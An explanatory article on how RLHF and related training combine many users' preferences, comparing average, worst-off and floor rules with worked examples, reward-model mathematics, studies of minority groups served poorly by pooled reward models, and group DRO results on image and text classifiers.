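# Should AI training protect the worst-served users or maximize average satisfaction?

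## Three ways to score a model that serves many people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard procedure to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

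One trained model usually serves everybody. Its users differ in language, background and what they want from an answer, so a change that pleases most of them can make the model worse for some. To decide whether one version of a model is better than another, a developer therefore needs a rule for combining many people's satisfaction into one judgment. The obvious rule is to take the average. The main alternative is to count only the satisfaction of the group that the model serves worst, and a compromise is to maximize the average while guaranteeing every group a minimum. People disagreed about these rules before language models existed. The economist John Harsanyi defended using the average, while the philosopher John Rawls defended giving priority to the worst-off.

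### From comparisons to a trained model

A developer starts with a model that can only continue text and teaches it to follow instructions by showing it example answers, about 10,000 of them for InstructGPT. People then compare two answers to the same prompt and mark which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce each mark to a win or loss before training, which discards how strongly the person felt. Lambert points out that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the other one.

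To turn wins and losses into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is typically the instruction-following language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each answer. Training adjusts it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ across all comparisons. This loss is 0.13 for a comparison where the reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by 2, and 2.13 where it puts that answer behind by 2.

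A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. If reward models fitted to two different groups both give a score of 3, that does not show that the groups are equally happy.

In the last step the developer trains the language model, which the literature now calls the policy $\pi$ because it works as a rule giving each possible answer a probability. The training maximizes

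$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected score. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, using KL divergence to measure the distance between their probability distributions. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximize its scores without restraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

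The penalty is meant to limit drift, but it also affects how often the trained model gives answers that only a minority prefers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the ideal solution, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose 90 of 100 judges prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted reward gap is then $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 90% of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 99% at $\beta = 0.5$, and practically always at $\beta = 0.1$.

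A 90–10 split could mean that each of 100 judges would pick A nine times in ten, or that 90 would always pick A and ten would always pick B. Pooled training, which fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons without recording who made which, cannot distinguish these populations. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual practice is to treat conflicting judgments as noise around a shared truth. The second population has no shared truth, so the fitted score is a compromise that neither group agreed to. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) expresses the preference that pooled training learns as an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback, which may be quite different from its share of the users.

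### The average, the minimum and the floor

Let $w_g$ be the share of users who belong to group $g$, and let $u_g(\pi)$ be that group's mean satisfaction with policy $\pi$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rule chooses the policy with the highest mean across all users:

$$\max_\pi \sum_g w_g\, u_g(\pi)$$

The worst-off rule, also known as maximin, chooses the policy whose worst-served group does best:

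$$\max_\pi \min_g u_g(\pi)$$

The floor rule chooses the highest average among the policies that give every group at least a set minimum $b$:

$$\max_\pi \sum_g w_g\, u_g(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_g(\pi) \ge b \text{ for every } g$$

Take 90 majority users, 10 minority users and three candidate models.

| Model | 90 majority users | 10 minority users | Average | Worst group | Chosen by |
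|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.30 | average rule |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | floor rule with $b = 0.5$ |
| R | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | worst-off rule |

Moving from P to Q gives each majority user 0.10 less and each minority user 0.30 more. Over the whole population, that is 9 points lost and 3 gained. Moving from Q to R loses the majority 16.2 points and gains the minority 0.2, a ratio of 81 to 1. R still ranks higher under the worst-off rule, because losses to the majority don't matter under that rule until the majority becomes the worst-served group. R ranks first because its minimum is highest, not because its two numbers are equal. A model that gave the groups 0.95 and 0.63 would rank above it.

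Depending on where the floor is set, the floor rule can agree with either of the other two rules or choose a candidate between theirs. It picks P with a floor of 0.3 or less, Q with a floor above 0.3 and up to 0.6, and R with a floor above 0.6 and up to 0.62. No candidate can meet a higher floor. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if each person's satisfaction is a linear function of fixed features of an answer, imposing a floor amounts to taking a weighted average with extra weight on whoever would otherwise fall below it. In the example, Q beats P once each minority user counts for more than three majority users, but R beats Q only once each counts for more than 81. Someone who finds a weight of three reasonable and 81 absurd has a reason to prefer a floor to the worst-off rule.

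The same researchers computed what different rules would do for 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Some of these people did worse than if a coin flip had chosen between the answers, both under the policy with the highest average satisfaction and under pooled RLHF. Setting a minimum satisfaction level for each person removed those cases by construction. Average satisfaction fell further as that minimum rose, and the loss came from accommodating a small number of people whose wishes, when met, made everyone else much less satisfied.

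One natural level for the floor is a coin flip. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers another, which requires that every type of user gain something from having the system. Some floor seems worth having, because maximizing the average alone does not protect any particular group. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a limited budget of human labels between groups, scoring each group by how accurately the training data represent its preferences. They constructed cases in which one group could have had a perfect score while the other still met its minimum, yet every division with the best average left the first group with an arbitrarily low score. They built these worst cases for a proof, so the cases do not show how often this happens.

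*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that when the score is the minimum welfare, a single person with zero welfare makes the whole score zero, regardless of how everyone else does. Taking the minimum over groups instead of individuals reduces the effect of any one person, but it hides badly served people inside groups that do well on average.

Pooled training and the average rule can favour different answers. Suppose 60 users prefer A to B by 3 points of Bradley–Terry score, and 40 prefer B to A by 6. The 60 choose A about 95% of the time and the 40 almost never do, so A wins 57% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher score. But B gives more total satisfaction, by 240 points to 180. Halpern and colleagues show that, in general, pooled win rates do not contain enough information to identify the answer with the highest average satisfaction.

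Protecting the worst-off requires even more information about people's preferences. With one comparison per person, the data look the same whether everyone is indifferent between two answers or the population is evenly split between people with strongly opposed preferences. A rule that protects the worst-off has to distinguish these cases. According to results collected in the same survey, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences under mild conditions. So a developer has to choose between these rules partly when collecting data, before training starts.

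### Why a model serves a group badly

The minority's 0.30 under model P could have any of three causes, and the remedy depends on which it is. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) makes a similar distinction for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. It splits a group's error into bias (the type of model fits the group poorly), variance (the model had too few examples to learn from) and noise (the group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available information). The causes of poor service in a language model correspond only roughly to these.

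First, the group may want something different. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* observes that if two groups make up 99% and 1% of users and want opposite things, the policy with the best average follows the 99% entirely. More data about the 1% will not help them under the average rule. But different preferences don't always conflict. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted positive film reviews of any length and the minority wanted short reviews of any tone, so a short, positive review would suit both.

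Second, the developer may have little data from the group. Its members may want much the same as everyone else, or something easy to supply, but the model was trained on too few of their comparisons to learn it. In that case the developer may not have to choose among P, Q and R. Suppose extra labelling produces a fourth model that gives the majority 0.90 and the minority 0.70. It scores best under all three rules. The rules conflict again only when labels are so scarce that collecting more from one group means collecting fewer from another.

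Third, the group may be harder or more expensive to serve, even with plenty of data and agreement about what a good answer is. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* proves that if one group's outcomes are inherently noisier, a developer can equalize the error rates only by finding new information or by accepting a worse predictor than the best one available. The second option can mean making predictions worse for the better-served group.

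Telephone and postal regulators have long dealt with customers who are expensive to serve. A universal service obligation is a legal duty to offer a service everywhere on set terms, even where it loses money. In the United States, every interstate telecommunications carrier must pay into the mechanisms that support universal service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. The comparison with AI training is fair because a legislature also had to choose between doing the best for the average customer and asking that customer to give something up so that the expensive one gets service too.

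The worst-served group need not be the smallest under any of these causes. A small group will do well under pooled training if it wants what the majority wants, while a large group that supplies few of the comparisons can do badly. Difficulty also matters independently of size. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups training problems by difficulty, since frequent or easy problems can dominate an average, and then applies group DRO, which trains on the worst group's loss. The worst-served group may also differ from the one a developer meant to protect. Ding and colleagues distinguish the two because a group that matters most to an application may already be well represented.

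Measurements of which group a model serves worst can be unreliable. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments used to test toxicity detectors. The eight groups were defined by the identities that the comments mention. When the test data were redrawn at random from the same pool, the group that originally came last did so again in fewer than half of the draws. On two other benchmarks, the group that originally came last did so again in about nine draws out of ten.

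## A single reward model trained on a majority and a minority

Because pooled training ignores who made each comparison, the reward model can learn only how often each answer wins overall. The harm to the minority depends on its share of the data and how far its preferences differ from the majority's. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting error and measured this harm with simulated raters. Other researchers have worked out how far pooled training can fall short of the highest possible average satisfaction.

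### Why the fit is a weighted mixture

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Let $p_g$ be the chance that a random member of group $g$ prefers A, and let $\eta_g$ be that group's share of the comparisons. A comparison picked at random from the pooled data comes from group $g$ with probability $\eta_g$, so A wins it with probability

$$\bar p = \sum_g \eta_g\, p_g$$

Now let $q$ be the reward model's predicted chance that A wins. Each comparison that A wins costs $-\log q$, and each one that B wins costs $-\log(1-q)$. The average loss is

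$$L(q) = -\bar p \log q - (1-\bar p)\log(1-q)$$

The groups appear in this formula only through $\bar p$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{\bar p}{q} + \frac{1-\bar p}{1-q} = 0, \qquad \text{so } q = \bar p$$

The best prediction is the mixture itself. Collecting more data in the same proportions only brings the reward model closer to it.

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a majority that prefers A nine times in ten, and 20% from a minority that prefers B nine times in ten. Then $\bar p = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and the fitted score gap is $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05 in favour of A. Reward models trained separately on each group would put A ahead by 2.2 for the majority and B ahead by 2.2 for the minority. The pooled model therefore ranks the answers correctly for the majority, though with too small a gap, and incorrectly for the minority. If the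 language model starts out giving both answers equally often, training it on these scores with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ makes it give A 89% of the time.

The groups' disagreement also leaves a loss that training cannot remove:

$$\sum_g \eta_g\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_g \,\|\, q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, q) + \sum_g \eta_g\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_g \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Training can bring $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, q)$ down to zero. The remaining sum does not contain $q$ and measures how far the groups are from their mixture. In the example, the average loss cannot fall below 0.57, whereas separate reward models for the two groups would reach 0.33. A developer watching the pooled loss could not tell disagreement between the groups from ordinary noise.

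### A lower limit on the mismatch

Chakraborty and colleagues assume that a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its features by a list of weights, $\phi$, and adding up the results. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that pooled training finds and $\phi^*_u$ the weights that would fit group $u$ alone. Their bound is

$$\|\phi^* - \phi^*_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

The left side is the distance between the pooled weights and the group's own. On the right, $1-\eta_u$ is the share of the data that comes from everybody else, and $D$ is the largest size an answer's list of features can have. The remaining term, $\epsilon$, measures how unusual the group is. It is the distance between the preferences of $u$ and another group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group other than $u$. Distances between preferences are measured in total variation, which for a single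 pair of answers is the difference between the groups' chances of preferring A. With only two groups, nothing is subtracted, so $\epsilon$ is the distance between them.

The proof for two groups starts from the fact that the mixture differs from group $u$'s preference by $(1-\eta_u)$ times the distance between the groups. In the 80–20 example, this is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ for the minority, the difference between 0.74 and 0.10, and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ for the majority. Changing the weights by one unit can change a Bradley–Terry probability by at most $4D$, so an error of 0.64 in the probability requires an error of at least $0.64/(4D)$ in the weights.

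The bound is loose. If answers have a single feature, equal to 1 for A and −1 for B, the bound puts the minority's mismatch at 0.16 or more, while the actual mismatch is 1.62. The bound is more useful for showing what the mismatch depends on. A tiny group with ordinary tastes has an $\epsilon$ of zero or less, so the bound does not establish any harm to it. In the proof, "minority" means the group whose preferences lie furthest from the others, whatever its size. Another theorem extends the result to the trained language model, where the group's shortfall grows with the same two quantities and shrinks as the KL penalty gets stronger.

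The proof also assumes that one reward model can reproduce the mixture exactly. That is true for a single pair of answers but generally fails for more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when several groups each follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a single set of Bradley–Terry scores generally cannot match their combined win rates. The reward model then has to compromise between pairs of answers as well as between groups.

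### What simulated minorities lose

To test the effect of group size, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. Each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. They trained a single reward model on mixtures ranging from equal numbers of each group to ten majority users per minority user, then measured how often it ranked each group's preferred answer higher.

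| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain mean | Mean weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Between the first row and the last, the minority lost 28.4 points and the majority gained 4.8. The paper's "total" is the plain mean of the two groups, which falls steadily because it counts the minority as half the population at every ratio. A developer who tested the model on a representative sample of users would instead see the weighted mean, which is about 69% in both rows. At 10:1, the majority's small gain offsets the minority's large loss because the majority has ten times as many people.

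Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy on the minority had already happened at a 2:1 ratio, when the minority still supplied a third of the data. At that ratio, the model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. At higher ratios, its accuracy kept falling for the minority and did not rise for the majority.

The two groups did not always want opposite things, or the two accuracies would have averaged about 50% at every ratio. Shrinking the minority also changes two things at once, its weight in the fit and the number of examples it supplies. One language model simulated all the test users, ten per group, so a difference of a point or two means little, but a fall of 28 points is hard to attribute to chance.

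A minority can lose out even when its preferences are compatible with the majority's. In the film-review experiment, one group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short, positive review would have pleased everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues drew 80% of the comparisons from the first group and 20% from the second, then ran ordinary RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The trained model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Their proposed alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the language model for whichever group is currently worst off, and it produced reviews that were both positive and short.

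Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found the same kind of gap on two larger benchmarks of users with varied tastes. On Personal-LLM, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 87.9% of the majority's choices and 56.7% of the minority's, or 83.2% overall. On DSP, the figures were 78.8% and 31.5%, or 71.7% overall. These numbers imply that the minority made up about 15% of each test set, which is why the overall scores look respectable. For the minority on DSP, the model did much worse than guessing, since it ranked the response they rejected higher on most pairs.

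Zhao and colleagues also tested reward models that receive information about the individual user, and found that most of the gap on DSP was avoidable. Their own method trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one model to imitate the right specialist for each user. It predicted 74.5% of the minority's choices on DSP and left the majority's accuracy at 78.7%. But information about the user doesn't always help. GPO, an earlier personalized method, had an accuracy of 34.0% for the Personal-LLM minority, which was worse than the standard model. The majority's comparisons can still dominate training even when the model can tell users apart.

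A smaller study appears at first to replicate the ratio experiment. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. Some raters wanted concise answers, some detailed and some technical. One pooled reward model was right 56.2% of the time for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst, a gap of 15.9 points. When the researchers sorted the raters into three clusters by the answers they had chosen and trained a reward model for each cluster, the gap fell to 9.6 points.

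This is weak evidence about the effect of group size, because the researchers assigned 20 raters to each group. The paper's tables still label one group the majority and the other two minorities. The pooled model was also right only 46.9% of the time overall, worse than chance, so almost any working method would have looked like an improvement. The narrower gap is uncertain too, because a quarter of the raters served as the test set, which leaves roughly 80 comparisons per group and a sampling error of five or six points on each accuracy. The stronger result is that overall accuracy rose to 67.9% and every group gained. When groups want answers of different lengths, a single score can serve all of them badly, even if they are the same size.

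### Evidence from real raters

All of these experiments used simulated raters or benchmark users with clear-cut tastes, and real people are harder to sort into groups. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from language models. Raj trained a pooled reward model on comparisons from 1,113 of them, and it predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. We can't tell from this overall figure whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

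Raj also studied how people use a 0–100 rating scale, since some score more generously than others and some spread their scores more widely. Adjusting for each person's habits cut the error in predicting that person's ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Demographic categories could not replace this individual adjustment. Among age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency, only gender had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how generously people scored. These results concern rating habits and don't show whether demographic groups prefer different answers. But they suggest that balancing a dataset by demographics may leave much of the variation between people unaccounted for.

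A large group can be badly served too. *The Ghost Annotator*, a 2026 study, compared language models' judgments with those of human content moderators and found that the largest demographic group in its pool, 169 people, was consistently among the worst matched. Models from different organizations gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the cause precedes the final training on the moderation task. If so, adding more of that group's labels at that stage may do little.

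Some of the measured gaps between real groups come from having more raters in one group than in another. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that if five people from one group rate an item and only one person from another does, a model has five chances to match somebody in the larger group. The researchers therefore kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each item and averaged the results over 20 draws. The gaps shrank substantially in models without instruction training, and a few changed direction. They also shrank in instruction-trained models, but the racial gap kept its direction in every one.

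Raters can also express a preference only when the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that answers sampled from one model in the usual way are too alike for training to pick up people's differing preferences. The paper therefore introduced a dataset of answers deliberately generated to differ from one another. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. If no rater ever sees the kind of answer a minority wants, reweighting the comparisons cannot recover that preference.

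Together, the real-rater studies suggest that pooled models serve some people worse than others. They do not repeat the ratio experiment, in which researchers changed a group's share of the data and found that the model became less accurate for that group, so the size of that effect among real users is unknown.

### How pooled training can miss the best average

Pooled training can fail to maximize average satisfaction, as an earlier example showed, so it can't always be defended as sacrificing a minority for the sake of the average. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. B has the higher average, 0.66 against 0.36. B is also better for the worse-off group, so the worst-off rule picks it too.

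Whether pooled training picks B depends on how noisily people choose. Let $s$ measure the sharpness of their choices, so that a person prefers A with probability $\sigma(s(u_A - u_B))$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values that person gives the two answers. (Papers usually write $s$ as $\beta$, which is also the letter for the unrelated KL penalty.) At $s = 5$, the 60% pick A only 62% of the time, because they barely care, and the 40% pick it about 1% of the time. A wins 38% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. At $s = 50$, the 60% pick A more than 99% of the time, so A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. The switch happens at about $s = 16$. More consistent raters make the outcome worse here, because the inconsistency of the 60% was the only evidence that their preference was slight.

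Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss with a ratio that they call distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average satisfaction any allowed policy could reach}}{\text{average satisfaction of the policy the method produces}}$$

A distortion of 1 means nothing was lost. If pooled training in the example settles entirely on A, the distortion is $0.66/0.36$, or about 1.8. A method's overall distortion is its worst case across all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons and a scale from 0 to 1 for each person's satisfaction.

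To find the worst case for RLHF, Gölz and colleagues use a connection with voting. The Borda rule, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, ranks each candidate by how often voters prefer it to a randomly chosen rival. Pooled reward models rank answers in the same way if they can give every answer its own score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's score is zero, which requires

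$$\text{actual win rate of } y = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

where $z$ is a rival drawn at random from the answers used for comparison. The right side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises. An answer with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher score.

The bounds that follow depend on how sharply people choose and on whether a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point.

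| Method | Worst-case distortion without a KL limit | Worst-case distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about $s$, at most on the order of $s^2$ | can grow exponentially with $s$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about $s/2$ | about $s/2$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about $s/2$ | at least about $s/2$ |

Without using scores, Nash learning from human feedback searches for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy within the same KL limit. Its worst case matches the lower bound for every method that has one comparison per person, so no method can improve on that worst case without more information. The guarantee is still weak when choices are sharp. At $s = 5$ it allows the average to fall to about 40% of the best possible, and at $s = 50$ to 4%. In the 60–40 example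 with $s = 50$, Nash learning also chooses A, because A wins most of the comparisons.

The people who lose in the general worst case are a small minority with strong preferences. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a few people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount. At $s = 10$, for example, the minority could be 4.8% of people and the tiny amount 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the data don't distinguish the minority's answer from the rest, even though it gives about five times the average satisfaction of any other.

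With a KL limit, RLHF can also fail in the other direction, favoring a handful of people over almost everyone else. Suppose again that $s = 10$, and that all but 2 users in 10,000 value A at 0.1, B at 0 and a third answer, C, at 1. The remaining two value only B. Raters nearly always compare A or B with C, and both nearly always lose. But the two users who value B choose it over C almost every time, which raises B's win rate against C to 0.025%, compared with 0.022% for A. If the language model starts with almost no chance of producing C, the KL limit leaves it a choice between A and B. RLHF moves it to B, although A gives 500 times the average satisfaction. This failure requires C to make up more than 99.99% of the sampled answers, so it should not be expected in practice, but it refutes the idea that pooled training always sides with the majority.

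The same weakness appears in a milder form in ordinary cases, because an answer's win rate depends on which answers it was compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal groups and three answers. When the third answer's share of the sample rises from 2% to 4%, the reward model ranks a different answer first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. They then tested the effect on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using people's responses to estimate how much each political group valued each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The respondents were answering survey questions and never compared a language model's answers.

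Borda ranking also tends to favour compromises. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group strongly wants long summaries, an equally large group strongly wants short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average, but pooled training ranks medium first. Medium is also best under the worst-off rule, since every other length leaves some users with nothing. Pooled training can therefore match the average rule, the worst-off rule or neither, depending on the population and on which answers raters compared.

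### Repairing the average

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose a fix that doesn't require knowing who made each comparison. They first explain why pooled training gets the average wrong. If scores are linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the pooled weights are a weighted average of individuals' weights, and people whose choices are more predictable count for less than they would under the average rule. Under their formula, someone whose typical score gap is 10 has only about twice the influence of someone whose typical gap is 1, while the average rule would give that person ten times the influence.

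The fix is to replace the logarithmic loss with a count of wrong predictions. The reward model is then scored only on whether it predicts the winner of each comparison, so matching the winning margin doesn't improve its score. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the ranking by average satisfaction if people's tastes vary symmetrically around the mean, so that for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount.

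They tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another. The standard reward model disagreed with the population's true average preference on 12–13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. The sign estimator also did better than sorting users into two, three or five clusters and fitting a reward model to each. The personas' tastes did not meet the symmetry condition, so the method can still work when that condition doesn't hold exactly.

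The sign estimator cannot fix the 60–40 example, where many people slightly favour A and fewer are strongly against it. At $s = 50$, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a method that predicts the more frequent winner will choose A. With only two answers, the sign estimator always picks the same one as ordinary pooled training, and its advantage comes from fitting many pairs at once.

When tastes are lopsided, a developer needs more information about the raters. Shirali and colleagues show that if someone from every group judges every pair, the developer can recover the average by training only on pairs where all the groups agree. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that raters who all agree will favour one answer depend on the sum of everyone's score gaps between the two. The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated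 groups that preferred different answer lengths. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

The drawback is that this method discards every comparison on which people disagree, and the researchers prove that with more than three groups, no consistent method of this type can use those comparisons. If five people represented the 60–40 population at $s = 50$, all five would agree on B about three times in ten million. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores avoids discarding these comparisons, but it requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. None of these fixes would help the minority in the 80–20 example, where both groups feel equally strongly and A does have the higher average.

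## Training image and text classifiers for their worst group

The repairs described so far are meant to raise the average. A developer who wants the worst-off rule has to change what training minimizes, and researchers worked out how to do that mainly on classifiers. Each image or sentence in these experiments has a correct label, so accuracy replaces satisfaction and the groups never want different answers. Classifiers do badly on some groups because those groups are rare in the training data or hard to classify, so the results apply to those causes of poor service, not to conflicting preferences.

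Current practice comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which made an existing method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), work on large neural networks. Group DRO trains on the worst group's loss and requires a group label on every training example, though later methods relax this requirement.

### One step of group DRO

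Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. Ordinary training minimizes the loss averaged over all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Group DRO instead solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are never negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weights that make the sum largest put everything on the group with the highest loss. The right side is more useful in practice, because an algorithm can shift the weights gradually. An earlier algorithm jumped to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings.

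Their training step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, take an example from it and measure the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose a majority and a minority each start with a weight of 0.5, and $\eta = 1$. In the first round, the algorithm draws a minority example with a loss of 1.2. The minority's weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{1.2} = 1.66$, and dividing by the new total of 2.16 gives 0.77 for the minority and 0.23 for the majority. The model then takes 77% of a full step towards fitting that example. In the second round, the algorithm draws a majority example with a loss of 0.2. The majority's weight rises to $0.23 \times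 e^{0.2} = 0.28$, and dividing by the new total of 1.05 gives 0.73 for the minority and 0.27 for the majority. The model then takes 27% of a full step towards fitting the majority example.

If the algorithm keeps drawing both groups equally often, the minority's weight grows while its loss is higher than the majority's and shrinks when its loss is lower, regardless of the minority's size. Real step sizes are much smaller than in this example (at $\eta = 0.1$, the same two rounds would take the minority's weight only to 0.525). The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but only for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

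### Why it failed at first

Each of the three test datasets contains a shortcut that works for most examples and fails for a few. For Waterbirds, the researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A network can classify most of these images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

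The task in CelebA is to say whether the celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man, so a network can treat a male face as evidence of dark hair. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have such a word in a second sentence that the first implies. Each group in these experiments is one combination of correct label and shortcut feature, so each image dataset has four groups and MultiNLI has six.

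Ordinary networks trained until the loss stopped falling classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. On new examples, their worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for Waterbirds, 41.1% for CelebA and 65.7% for MultiNLI. A large network can memorize 56 unusual images without learning what a waterbird looks like. Once it has memorized them, every group's training loss is close to zero, so giving one group's loss more weight has almost no effect. Group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it by less than a percentage point on MultiNLI. It raised the Waterbirds figure to 76.9%, although the paper describes all three results as similar to ordinary training.

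The remedy was regularization, which here means anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large parameters, up to 10,000 times its usual strength, and early stopping, which meant one pass through the images instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. With regularization, the worst group still had some loss left to reduce.

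### What early stopping gained and cost

Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary, to convergence | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 60.0% | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

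Compared with ordinary training to convergence, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 4.1, 3.0 and 1.1 points.

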